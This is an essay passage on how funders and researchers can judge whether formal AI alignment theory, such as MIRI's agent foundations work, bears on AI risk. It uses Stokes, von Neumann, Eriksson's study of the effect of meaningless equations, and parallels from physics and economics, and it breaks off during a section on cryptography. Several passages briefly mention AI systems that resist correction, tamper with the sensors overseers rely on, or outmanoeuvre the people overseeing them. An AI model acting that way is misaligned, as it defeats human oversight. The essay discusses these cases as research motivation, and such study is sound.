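# How to Tell Whether Mathematical AI Alignment Research Bears on the Risk

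## What the distinction is and why it is hard to draw

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Researchers worry that a very capable system with the wrong goals would act against human interests and resist correction, and some think this could end in human extinction. Much of their work is training and testing existing AI models, but formal alignment research mainly produces definitions, mathematical models and theorems. One branch, agent foundations, seeks a mathematical account of agents (roughly, anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals), their reasoning and their goals.

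Two organisations come up often in arguments about this branch. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and called its own part of that work "highly reliable agent design". It now puts policy and public communication first (MIRI, 2024). Open Philanthropy has funded AI safety research since 2015 and has helped the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

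### A formal question and the worry behind it

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's founding research agenda, describes a closed box with one input chute and two output chutes. Inside is a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly elaborate contraption that takes a ball and drops it into one of the two output chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box will be unsure where the ball will come out, and ordinary probability theory handles that kind of uncertainty well.

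If the same person is then given the full blueprint, the answer is fixed, but working it out might take years, so the person is still unsure. Probability theory does not allow for this second doubt. If a statement B (the blueprint) logically implies a statement L (the ball exits left), the axioms require P(L) ≥ P(B), so anyone with P(B) = 1 must also have P(L) = 1. The axioms fit only a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows. Researchers use the term logical uncertainty for doubt about facts that follow from what one knows but take too much work to deduce. The formal question is what rules should govern the credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) of a reasoner in this position.

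An AI system that weighs a long plan or runs software cannot work out every consequence in advance, so it will do nearly all its reasoning under logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people who want to rely on such a system in untested situations need to know what makes that kind of reasoning reliable.

Soares and Fallenstein report that Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable set of starting credences over logical sentences, and that Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computation can approximate it. A funder wants to know whether anyone will ever build a safer AI system because of this result, and the proof doesn't help answer that question.

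### Motive and bearing

In problem-driven research, people choose and drop questions according to how they bear on a stated problem. In theory pursued for its appeal, people choose questions mainly because they find them elegant, deep or enjoyable, whatever reason they give. Dropping questions matters as much as choosing them. A researcher who took up a question because of AI risk, and keeps at it for its beauty after the connection to the risk no longer holds, has moved from the first kind of research to the second.

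Both definitions are about researchers' motives, whereas bearing is a property of the work. A result bears on the risk if somebody can use it, directly or through later research, to make the harm less likely. People easily confuse the two, but whether researchers are sincerely worried or just enjoy the mathematics doesn't show whether their work is useful.

The idea that enjoyment and usefulness diverge in research has a respectable history. Vannevar Bush, who led the American scientific effort in the Second World War, wrote in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier* that people do basic research without thought of practical ends, and warned that applied work would drive out pure work wherever the two mixed. Policymakers came to picture research as a line running from basic to applied. The political scientist Donald Stokes criticized that picture in his book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997).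 His main example was Louis Pasteur, who wanted both to understand disease at the most fundamental level and to deal with anthrax in sheep, rabies in people and spoilage in wine. In *Completing the Bush Model*, a lecture on the same theme, Stokes points out that Pasteur belongs at both ends of the line at once, so a line is the wrong way to represent research.

Stokes replaced it with two yes-or-no questions: whether a quest for fundamental understanding inspires the research, and whether considerations of use do. Niels Bohr's work towards a model of the atom was inspired only by the quest for understanding, so it counts as pure basic research. Thomas Edison's work was inspired only by use, which makes it pure applied research. Pasteur had both motives, and Stokes called his kind of work "use-inspired basic research". Stokes did not name the fourth category, where neither motive is present,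 but said it isn't empty. Edison's case is also a warning against attending too strictly to the practical goal. He once heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an effect he could not have expected, wrote it down and went back to making light bulbs. Stokes suggests that if Edison had followed it up, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron.

In judging alignment theory, this classification is useful only for showing that a researcher's delight in a problem is no evidence against the usefulness of the work. It can't do more because both of Stokes's questions are about what inspires research, not what results from it. His examples are also famous people whose work succeeded. He doesn't count those who combined curiosity with a practical aim and produced nothing useful, and there must have been many.

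The table changes when it has a separate axis for whether the research bears on a practical problem. That problem is AI risk in the right-hand column and some other practical need in the left-hand column, because the systems that would show whether formal alignment theory works do not exist yet.

| | Bears on a practical problem | Does not, or has not so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem-driven** | Pasteur's work on disease and spoilage | MIRI's research push of 2017–2020 |
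| **Pursued for its appeal** | Bohr's model of the atom | Solomonoff induction |

Bohr had no immediate use in mind, yet in Stokes's words his ideas "remade the world". The MIRI case is the opposite. In 2017 the institute turned from agent foundations to a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, and in December 2020 it announced that the push had "largely failed". It meant that its two leading researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in the work to keep their main efforts there. This was the judgement of the people involved, and it doesn't show that the results were worthless. But problem-driven researchers are supposed to give up a programme when they lose hope in it, so the motive looks sound even though the work did not succeed.

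Solomonoff induction is the shakiest of the four. It is an idealised method of prediction, published by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, that considers every explanation a computer could run and favours the simpler ones. Hutter later extended it to an ideal agent called AIXI, which acts as well as predicts. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that the two "don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems" (quoted in Rice and Manheim, 2022, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*). Soares and Fallenstein, however, credit Solomonoff's work with producing many useful tools for theorists. Solomonoff was trying to formalise induction, not to prevent a catastrophe, but it is only a guess that elegance attracted him.

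Living researchers are no easier to sort. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, is unusually open about having mixed motives. The wish to understand things drives Altair from moment to moment, but Altair directs the theorising with a list of problems whose solutions could plausibly help with AI risk. Altair's natural inclination would be to learn all of mathematics first and never get past that step, so Altair starts with problems and studies a field only after it would have helped a few times. Both motives can also affect a single decision. The agenda leaves out functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice that is a core topic in agent foundations, partly because MIRI has covered it and partly because it never much interested Altair.

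Motive is still some evidence. A person who drops questions once they no longer bear on the risk will, over the years, spend more time on relevant questions than a person who doesn't. But this holds only if the person judges correctly which questions still bear on the risk, and that judgment is what is in dispute. A stated motive is also weak evidence. When a funder pays for work on AI risk, every applicant has a reason to profess concern about it, so professing it does little to distinguish one proposal from another. A record of questions taken up and then dropped, with reasons, is better evidence.

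### Two possible errors

A funder can pay for theory that turns out to be irrelevant, or can reject theory whose use appears late.

The first error costs money, but the researchers' time is probably the larger loss. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 620 full-time technical researchers in AI safety, and lists MIRI's ten-person agent foundations work as closed in 2024. In a field this small, several years of a capable person's attention matter. How much the field loses depends on what that person would otherwise have done. Altair thinks an additional person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI development, but does theory because of a comparative advantage in it.

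Irrelevant theory can also do harm. People may take a theorem about idealised agents as a reason to trust a real one. The theory may also help people build the dangerous systems. Rice and Manheim record that Wei Dai, who originated one of the decision theories MIRI studied, gave this as a reason for stopping work on the subject. Soares and Fallenstein partly agree, since they expect that progress on their topics might make intelligent systems in general easier to design.

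The second error is harder to see because no one notices when a theorem is missing. The harm comes later, when engineers need a concept that does not exist and cannot develop it quickly. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the full tree of possible moves and work backward through it. The tree is far too large to build, so a reviewer who insisted on a practical player could reasonably have rejected the idea. Yet trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of computer chess, and without them it would be hard to say why any shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of foundation for general intelligence before anyone builds the systems that need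 it.

They consider the second error worse. They write that starting early risks being irrelevant, while making no preparations carries substantially larger risks. This is true, but it compares formal theory only with doing nothing. A funder in 2026 is choosing between formal theory and other alignment research, and the argument doesn't help with that choice.

Theory that becomes useful only after the danger has arrived is, for this purpose, as useless as theory that never does. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, would arrive; the median was 9 years and the mean 14.6. Altair, writing in the same year, expected only incremental results on a scale of years and hoped for a substantial body of work after six. That leaves little time to turn the results into engineering.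 MIRI has grown more pessimistic that technical research will succeed unless policy gives the field more time. For anyone who accepts these forecasts, the chance that theory with a late use will be useful in time fell between 2014 and 2024, even though the theory did not get worse.

### Why the usual checks are weak

Mathematicians check their work by proof, which establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose a theorem states that any agent meeting conditions A, B and C will accept being switched off. A careful reader, or a computer, can confirm the theorem without knowing whether any AI system meets those conditions, or whether the formal definition of "accept being switched off" matches what an operator means by it. Every formal model also leaves things out. Rice and Manheim observe that each such simplification amounts to a further assumption that nothing critical was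 omitted, and the proof does not cover that assumption.

Experiment would normally take over at this point. Soares and Fallenstein split a formal understanding of a safe system into two parts: knowing precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and knowing precisely why this particular system should solve it. Work on the second part, they say, must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. Today's models can stand in for some purposes. But the case that the theory is for is a system able to outmanoeuvre the people overseeing it, and Altair's reason for thinking theory unusually important is that there may be only one chance to get such a system right. (Altair, who in *Agent foundations* calls the field neither really mathematics nor really science, finds it hard even to think how experiments would be relevant.)

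Continued funding does not show that research is relevant either. A company that fails to make a profit eventually runs out of money and closes, but philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving acknowledges, has no comparable mechanism for moving money towards what works. A foundation can therefore fund an irrelevant research programme for as long as it likes.

That leaves the judgement of experts. Agent foundations touches philosophy, mathematics and computer science, and Rice and Manheim note that none of these disciplines has fully evaluated it. Open Philanthropy tried to fill this gap with its 2016 review of MIRI. Experts also need to know which claim they are judging, and the field has been vague about this. Rice and Manheim found four different arguments for how highly reliable agent design would reduce the risk. The most modest is that it adds some useful understanding. A stronger one is that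 researchers have no hope of aligning advanced AI while they remain so confused about what agents are. The third is that the work will produce a theory precise enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up. The fourth is that the theory will be precise enough to predict roughly how any advanced system will behave, however its makers built it. Defenders have sometimes used more than one of these arguments, or have left it unclear which they meant. Some critics seem to attack the fourth, which, as far as Rice and Manheim could find, no MIRI researcher had made.

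## How mathematical appeal comes to steer a research agenda

When proof, experiment and funding all fail to correct a line of theory that no longer bears on the risk, researchers' own sense of a good problem strongly influences what they work on next. A research programme can then drift far from the risk through sincere choices that each looked reasonable to the person who made them.

The process begins with a real worry, such as whether people can rely on an AI system's reasoning in situations where nobody has tested it. That worry is too vague to prove anything about, so a researcher finds a formal question that captures part of it, for example how a reasoner should set its credences under logical uncertainty.

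The formal question has many versions. One with a realistic limit on computing time and a messy environment would be closer to the worry, but hardly anyone could prove a theorem about it. A version that gives the reasoner unlimited computing time is simpler, and known techniques work on it. Researchers sensibly start there and plan to add the complications back later.

Then someone proves a theorem. Other people can check, cite and teach it, which they can't easily do with a half-formed worry, so the person who proved it gains a reputation. The theorem also attracts people who like that kind of mathematics, and they often learn the subject from the theorem and the worry second-hand.

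Researchers tend to take their next question from the last result. After Sawin and Demski's impossibility proof, an obvious question was how far one would have to weaken the requirements on credences before some computation could meet them. That question is a good one and may well bear on the risk, but a mathematician who had never heard of AI risk would have asked it too. After several rounds of this, the risk may appear only in the opening paragraph of each paper.

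A rough test is to delete that paragraph and see whether any choice in the rest of the paper loses its justification. If none does, that means little for a single paper, because any long piece of research includes some purely technical work. Ten such papers in a row would be more worrying.

### Von Neumann's account

John von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician*, described much the same drift in mathematics as a whole. He had helped to found game theory and to design early computers, so he was not hostile to either abstract or practical work.

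Von Neumann compared mathematics with theoretical physics. Physicists mostly get their problems from outside: an experiment contradicts the theory, or two parts of the theory contradict each other, and they have to resolve the contradiction. A mathematician who gets stuck can move to another problem. Von Neumann concluded that mathematicians choose problems and judge success by mainly aesthetic criteria. They like a problem that is easy to state but very hard to make progress on until a surprising twist makes it easy. If the proof is long, they want a simple general principle that explains the complications. He admitted that he couldn't prove his claim about aesthetic criteria without going through many technical cases.

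On this account, alignment theorists take their problem from outside mathematics, as physicists do, but so far no experiment forces them to give up a bad theory, so in practice they have nearly as much freedom as mathematicians.

Von Neumann thought that mathematical ideas usually begin in experience and that a subject then starts to live "a peculiar life of its own". He warned that the subject may then develop along the line of least resistance and split into "a multitude of insignificant branches". This danger grows as the subject moves further from its source, especially in a second or third generation of work that is only indirectly inspired by reality. The style is usually classical at first, and he considered it a warning sign when it began to look baroque.

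He didn't define "baroque", and he declined to give examples because they would be too technical. In formal alignment research, it might mean definitions that accumulate conditions to rescue an earlier theorem, or results that interest only readers of the previous paper. Only someone who knows the subject well can tell necessary complexity from decoration, and most of those people work in it. The sign is also useful only for spotting drift. Researchers who formalised the wrong part of the worry at the start could prove short, classical, irrelevant theorems for years.

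Von Neumann thought a field's distance from its empirical source need not be bad if neighbouring subjects with closer empirical connections surround it, or if people with exceptionally good taste influence it. A funder can check the first condition by finding out whether the theorists work alongside people who train and test AI models, and whether those people ever change the theorists' minds. Taste is much harder to check, because the members of any school think its founder has it.

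The only remedy he saw was to put "more or less directly empirical ideas" back into the subject. For alignment theory, that would mean taking the next question from something an AI system did or an obstacle an engineer met, rather than from the last theorem.

His essay also contains the best defence of theory that has drifted. Mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory as abstract subjects, and both became very useful in physics, one after a decade and the other after a century. So a theory's distance from any application doesn't show that it is useless. Defenders of string theory and mathematical economics can appeal to the same history. But alignment theorists may not have that long. If the forecasts of MIRI's researchers are right, there is barely time for a decade's delay, let alone a century's.

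### Eriksson's experiment

Von Neumann was writing about people who understand the mathematics they admire. Many funders don't understand it, and mathematics may impress them for other reasons. Kimmo Eriksson tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career, thought people in his new fields sometimes used equations to make a paper look impressive, or mistook properties of a model for properties of the real world.

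He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. He asked for people with experience reading research reports, and all of the participants reported a postgraduate degree (88% a master's and the rest a doctorate). Each person read the abstracts of two real papers from good journals, one about food-sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers in the United States. Participants rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100.

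Eriksson added one sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, the foraging abstract for half the participants and the criminal-record abstract for the other half. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf. He had adapted it from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

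His measure was each person's rating of the abstract with the equation minus their rating of the abstract without it. The last column of the table shows the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, an effect size that can be compared across groups.

| Field of degree | People | Mean advantage of added equation | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 | −0.07 |
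| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 | 16.0 | 0.19 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 | 21.2 | 0.31 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 | 23.3 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 200 | +4.7 | 21.0 | 0.22 |

The overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .004 in the main analysis), and so was the difference between fields (p = .006). Within individual fields, the effect was significant only for the humanities and social science group and the "other" group. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

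Eriksson's abstract lists medicine among the fields where he did not find the effect, but a blog summary, Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013), reports that people with medical degrees were impressed and calls this disturbing. The abstract is right that he found no significant effect, though sixteen medical graduates are far too few to show that there isn't one. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the figures in the table runs from about −5.5 to +11.5 points, so medical graduates could resemble the scientists or the social scientists. For the 69 people in mathematics, science and technology, the interval is about −6 to +3, which makes an effect of 6.6 points unlikely in that group.

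There are other reasons for caution. Eriksson didn't assign people to fields, so, as he noted, something other than mathematical training might explain the difference between fields. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas a funder has money to lose and can ask questions.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and related findings have replicated poorly. A 2014 experiment reported that trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive. *Blinded with science*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science group FORRT, lists one attempt to repeat it, which failed. Another study found that people prefer scientific explanations padded with irrelevant detail from a more basic science. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* lists a failed replication of that study too. This second failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the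 replication also missed a particularly strong effect in the original, that of an explanation's quality, and so may have been a poor test. But *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies that could not reproduce the padding effect in general.

These studies are a reason to treat 6.6 points as a rough guess that is probably too high. They don't refute Eriksson, because none of them repeated his design.

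### Equations in front of trained reviewers

Reviewers of machine-learning papers are a useful comparison, since most have mathematical training and the equations they see are usually meaningful. An early analysis, *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018), found that a large number of theorems or equations was among the more informative features for predicting whether a paper would be accepted.

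Larger studies since then have found weaker associations. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, fitted simple statistical models to two collections of machine-learning papers, one drawn from preprints and the other from submissions to ICLR, a leading conference in the field. Among the preprints, the density of mathematical notation was the second-strongest predictor of acceptance, after paper length. With other measured features held equal, an increase of one standard deviation in notation density was associated with roughly 21% higher odds of acceptance for the preprints, but only about 6% for the ICLR submissions. For words such as "Theorem", "Lemma" and "Proof", the figures were about 6% and 3%.

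The ICLR figures are more reliable because the conference publishes its rejections. For the preprints, Konan and colleagues had to infer rejection when a paper used a conference's template but never appeared in its proceedings.

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of equations in ICLR papers with reviewers' scores. Papers with more equations tended to get higher scores for contribution, but the rank correlation, 0.054 across 8,586 papers, was very small, though statistically significant. Equation counts had no significant relation to either of the two novelty scores.

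This evidence is all correlational, and papers with more mathematics may be better on average. Even if quality explains none of the association, reviewers in this field don't seem easily impressed by notation.

Eriksson's result gives a funder without mathematical training a reason to distrust a favourable first impression of a formal proposal, particularly when the decision is close. If his finding about experienced readers holds, having read many proposals is no protection. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) recommends that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. A funder could adapt this by asking for the argument in plain words without equations, and checking whether it still gives a reason to expect less risk. Someone with the right training then has to confirm that the plain version describes the theorems accurately.

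A funder with mathematical training would probably have spotted the meaningless equation in Eriksson's study. Most theorems in alignment theory, however, are correct and meaningful, and the doubt is whether they matter. Eriksson didn't test whether trained readers overrate mathematics that is correct and elegant but irrelevant. If von Neumann was right about how mathematicians judge work, training makes people more sensitive to elegance. A mathematician on a funding panel is therefore a good check on whether the work is sound, but may be worse than an engineer at judging whether anyone needs it.

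### Which side is under the streetlight

The streetlight effect means working where progress is easy to make or see rather than where the problem is. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that's where the light is. People on each side of alignment research accuse the other side of doing this.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher known mainly for theory, criticizes most of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, recognizes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same time on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite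 sides in front of a human judge. He produces some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

Bob's output is easy to measure, but his effect on humanity's survival is very hard to measure. Wentworth argues that if this is repeated across the field, most of the people who remain will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. He concedes that under this model the easy problems could happen to be the right ones, but he takes it as given that they aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

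Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would remove the feedback she was counting on. She sees no way to begin on this problem, flinches, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice by saying that she needed a simplifying assumption, or that her work will help with near-term systems that can then solve the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that if she is argued out of one reason, she will only find another. This may describe some people well, but the theory is hard to test because a good reason for working on an easier problem looks just like a rationalisation.

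He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see footholds in the hard problems immediately, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field. Von Neumann's account gives some support to the recruiting, since physicists are used to taking their problems from outside. It counts against the separation, because a separate community would lose contact with the neighbouring empirical subjects that von Neumann thought could keep an abstract subject healthy. Seeing a foothold is also weak evidence of progress, because someone who quickly finds a clean formal version of a hard problem will feel that they are making progress too, much as Bob does.

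Commenters on the essay directed the same accusation at agent foundations. One called the field a castle in the clouds and said that alignment became grounded only when researchers began experimenting with real models. This commenter said that agent foundations "nerd-snipes" people, catching the technically minded with puzzles too interesting to put down. They said they had been slow to give the subject up because speculating about it is fun, while running an experiment involves drudgery. They also objected that Wentworth's example of a hard problem is posed in a worst-case form unrelated to any system that could plausibly exist.

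The same complaint came up in an earlier argument about MIRI. One alignment researcher described mentoring three people who could think well about alignment but believed they had to learn a lot of advanced mathematics before they could contribute. If that was common, the prestige of formal work was turning away useful people as well as attracting others.

Both accusations can be true. Wentworth's selection model requires only an output that funders can see and a benefit that they can't, and a theorem is as visible as an experiment. The story would work the same way if Bob liked logic and proved a small result about idealised agents every few months. Experiments are easy to show to other people and formal puzzles are pleasant to work on, so researchers on either side can end up choosing problems for reasons other than their bearing on the risk.

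Neither the number of papers nor the number of researchers shows which accusation is correct. We would expect many papers if either were true. MIRI's agent foundations group was tiny compared with the rest of the field, but we would expect that both if funders reward visible output and if experiments are more useful.

A better test would be to follow individual projects and see what happens when the reason for doing them weakens. If Wentworth is right, experimenters whose method works on an easy case will seldom try it on the hard version, such as one where the model can tamper with the sensors, but will still be funded. If the commenters are right, theorists who learn that real systems violate one of their assumptions will seldom change it, but will still attract recruits. Either prediction could be wrong while the other is right. If theorists had replaced the assumption of unlimited computation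 with a weaker one because of what engineers told them, that would be strong evidence against the charge of nerd-sniping, even if the puzzles first drew them in.

It also helps to see who uses the results. A theorem used only to prove the next theorem has the same problem as a benchmark that appears only in papers about benchmarks. If people outside the group have used a result to change how they build, test or restrict an AI system, that is evidence against either accusation.

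The two sides would first have to agree on which problem they are trying to solve. Another commenter suspected that they meant different things by alignment, with one side thinking of well-behaved current models and the other of a system that can outsmart everyone overseeing it. An experiment that is close to the first problem can be far from the second. Nobody seems to have done a study of this kind, though large funders already have much of the information it would need in grant applications, progress reports and renewal decisions.

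## Mathematical elegance in physics, economics, cryptography and machine learning

Formal alignment research is too young to show how elegant research programmes usually turn out. Physics, economics, cryptography and machine learning have longer records. In each field, researchers built a large body of work around a mathematically attractive idea, critics accused them of losing touch with the world, and we now know at least part of what happened next.

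### Physics: naturalness and string theory

Physicists call a theory natural if its dimensionless numbers (those without units such as metres or kilograms) are not much larger or smaller than 1. They think a number like 10⁻¹⁴ needs an explanation. The mass of the Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, breaks this rule. Quantum effects should contribute at least 13 orders of magnitude more than the measured mass, so some other term has to cancel them almost exactly. Supersymmetry, a family of theories that gives every known particle a partner, produces the cancellation automatically, but only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs boson.

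That condition meant that experiments could test naturalness. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator near Geneva, to find new particles besides the Higgs boson, but it hasn't. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, concludes that the data rule out a natural explanation of the Higgs mass, unless it is more complicated than physicists had thought.

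She also thinks the idea was unsound before the LHC ran. Calling a number unlikely requires a probability distribution, and we have only one set of laws of nature to sample. If a constant was equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that it lies within 10⁻¹⁴ of zero is 10⁻¹⁴, which looks like a coincidence. But if the distribution was itself about 10⁻¹⁴ wide, the same value is ordinary. Physicists choose a distribution about 1 wide, which already assumes that such a small value is unlikely.

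Hossenfelder concludes that naturalness is merely an aesthetic criterion. Some physicists agree, and Alexei Grinbaum quotes several of them in *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?* (2009). He adds that Paul Dirac was perhaps the most outspoken advocate of mathematical beauty in physics, and that pursuing it often led him to scientifically unproductive work.

*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) defends the principle and argues that most of Hossenfelder's criticisms address a different version of it. It defines naturalness as the expectation that physics at low energies shouldn't depend delicately on details at much higher energies. Something like this is plainly true, since nobody needs to know what the electrons in the Moon are doing to calculate its orbit. Hossenfelder accepts the example but says it concerns processes that really happen. Naturalness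 is about what would follow if the constants of nature were different, and no physical process changes those. She seems right that the Moon example doesn't establish the stronger claim about constants.

A principle can still be a useful guide to research without a proof. Supporters of naturalness usually cite three successes, but according to Hossenfelder, physicists recognised two of these as naturalness problems only after they had found the particles that solved them. The third led to the prediction of the charm quark. She also counts at least three failures, including the Higgs mass. That record would be respectable if the guesses were cheap to test, but they helped to motivate dozens of experiments, which she says cost billions of dollars.

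Sabine Hossenfelder discusses string theory only briefly in her book, as Jeremy Butterfield's review, *Lost in Math?* (2019), points out, although people often assume it is her main target. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, has been tested less stringently than naturalness because physicists don't yet understand it well enough to extract specific predictions. Many of them trust it anyway, and the philosopher Richard Dawid argues in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) that they may have good reasons.

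Dawid gives three arguments for string theory. Physicists have looked hard for an alternative and found none. Earlier theories in the same field, which physicists trusted on similar grounds, passed their tests. String theory has also explained things that nobody designed it to explain. He takes each of these as a sign that few rival theories are possible, which makes the known theory more likely to be right.

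He claims only that they confirm the theory in the Bayesian sense, where evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E) > P(H). The increase can be tiny, and he concedes that no single argument is enough. Perhaps physicists found no alternative because they weren't clever enough. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that no good alternative exists, a 60% chance that alternatives exist but are too hard to find, and a 30% chance that they exist and physicists would have found them by now. Finding none eliminates the last possibility, which raises the probability that no good alternative exists from 10% to only 10/70, or about 14%.

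The field's past successes help fill this gap, because scientists' limited cleverness can't explain why earlier theories kept passing tests. Dawid therefore thinks non-empirical support becomes significant only where the field has had empirical success elsewhere. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted almost unanimously before the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

This gives little reason to treat elegance as evidence for a theory. Dawid doubts that a theory becomes more credible when it inspires new mathematics, because thinking about a world more complicated than ours might inspire even more.

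Carlo Rovelli, a physicist, objects in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that any theory has "no alternatives" under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong, and that string theory does have alternatives. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) questions one of the likely precedents, Einstein's work on general relativity. Einstein was checking the theory against the orbit of Mercury while he was still developing it, and rival theories were circulating at the time. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) describes views on string theory as highly divergent.

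An alignment theorist who wanted to use Dawid's argument would need a series of earlier alignment theories that had passed tests on real systems, and no such series exists yet.

### Economics: models without data

In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under stated conditions, an idealised economy has a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Their work became a model of rigour for economic theory. Economists had plenty of data on prices and employment, but journals didn't require theorists to check their theories against it. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the theory places almost no restrictions on how total demand responds to prices, so it made few predictions that data could contradict.

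Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel prize for tables showing what each industry buys from the others, thought economists had stopped looking at the economy. His 1982 letter in *Science*, "Academic Economics", classified articles in the *American Economic Review* by method. Between 1977 and 1981, 54% presented mathematical models without any data, up from 50% in the previous five years. Only about 1% analysed data their authors had gathered themselves. Leontief complained of arbitrary assumptions leading to "precisely stated but irrelevant theoretical conclusions".

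His count doesn't show that any particular model was useless, and a healthy science needs some theory. But in 1988 Theodore Morgan made similar counts for other disciplines and found a much smaller share of such articles in physics and chemistry journals.

Debreu answered this kind of criticism in a presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1991. He argued that physicists can use loose mathematics because experiments will reveal their mistakes, while economists must be strict about logic because they lack a secure experimental base. Alignment theorists could make the same argument, probably with more justification, but strict logic doesn't establish whether a theory describes any real economy or AI system.

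Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for his own mathematical theory of growth, made a different complaint in "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth" (2015). He used "mathiness" to mean writing that mixes words and symbols, as good theory does, but connects them only loosely. The author can then prove something about the symbols and claim something else in words.

Romer contrasted Robert Solow's use of "capital" in 1956 with Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott's use of "location" in a 2010 paper. Solow's term referred to a variable in his equations, a figure in the national accounts, and machines and buildings that anyone could see. McGrattan and Prescott used "location" to name an input to production, but Romer argued that nothing in their paper gave the term a comparable meaning.

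Unlike the nonsense equation in Eriksson's experiment, mathiness can contain entirely correct algebra, so checking the proof won't expose it. A reader has to follow each important word from the introduction to the equations and back. Romer worried that readers would find this too much work and stop trusting mathematical theory. He blamed mathiness on academic politics, specifically loyalty to models in which no firm can influence prices. He was a party to the dispute over those models and chose the examples himself, so we can't infer from them how common mathiness is.

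The share of pure theory in leading journals has fallen a long way since Leontief's letter. Daniel Hamermesh (2013), in "Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing", classified articles from three of them, with these results (in per cent):

| Kind of article | 1963 | 1983 | 1993 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 51 | 58 | 32 | 19 |
| Theory with simulation | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Empirical, existing data | 39 | 35 | 48 | 30 |
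| Empirical, authors' own data | 9 | 2 | 9 | 34 |
| Experiment | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

This probably had causes besides criticism. Computers became cheap, large datasets became available, and economists found better ways to separate cause from correlation, so ambitious young economists could build their reputations on empirical work. If alignment is similar, better experiments will do more than complaints about elegance to draw researchers away from irrelevant theory.

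### Cryptography: proofs of security

Since the 1980s, cryptographers have tried to prove that their systems are secure, rather than relying on the fact that nobody has broken them yet. They define what an attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack. They then assume that some mathematical problem is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, and prove that anyone who could break the system could also solve that problem. If the problem is hard, no attacker of the kind they defined can break the system.

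This programme has had the harshest outside check of the four, because people attack cryptographic systems for a living. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes (2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to the security of real systems, and that it produces confusing and misleading papers. In *Another look at security definitions*, they write that even definitions with "an appealing logical elegance" fail to account for many types of attack.

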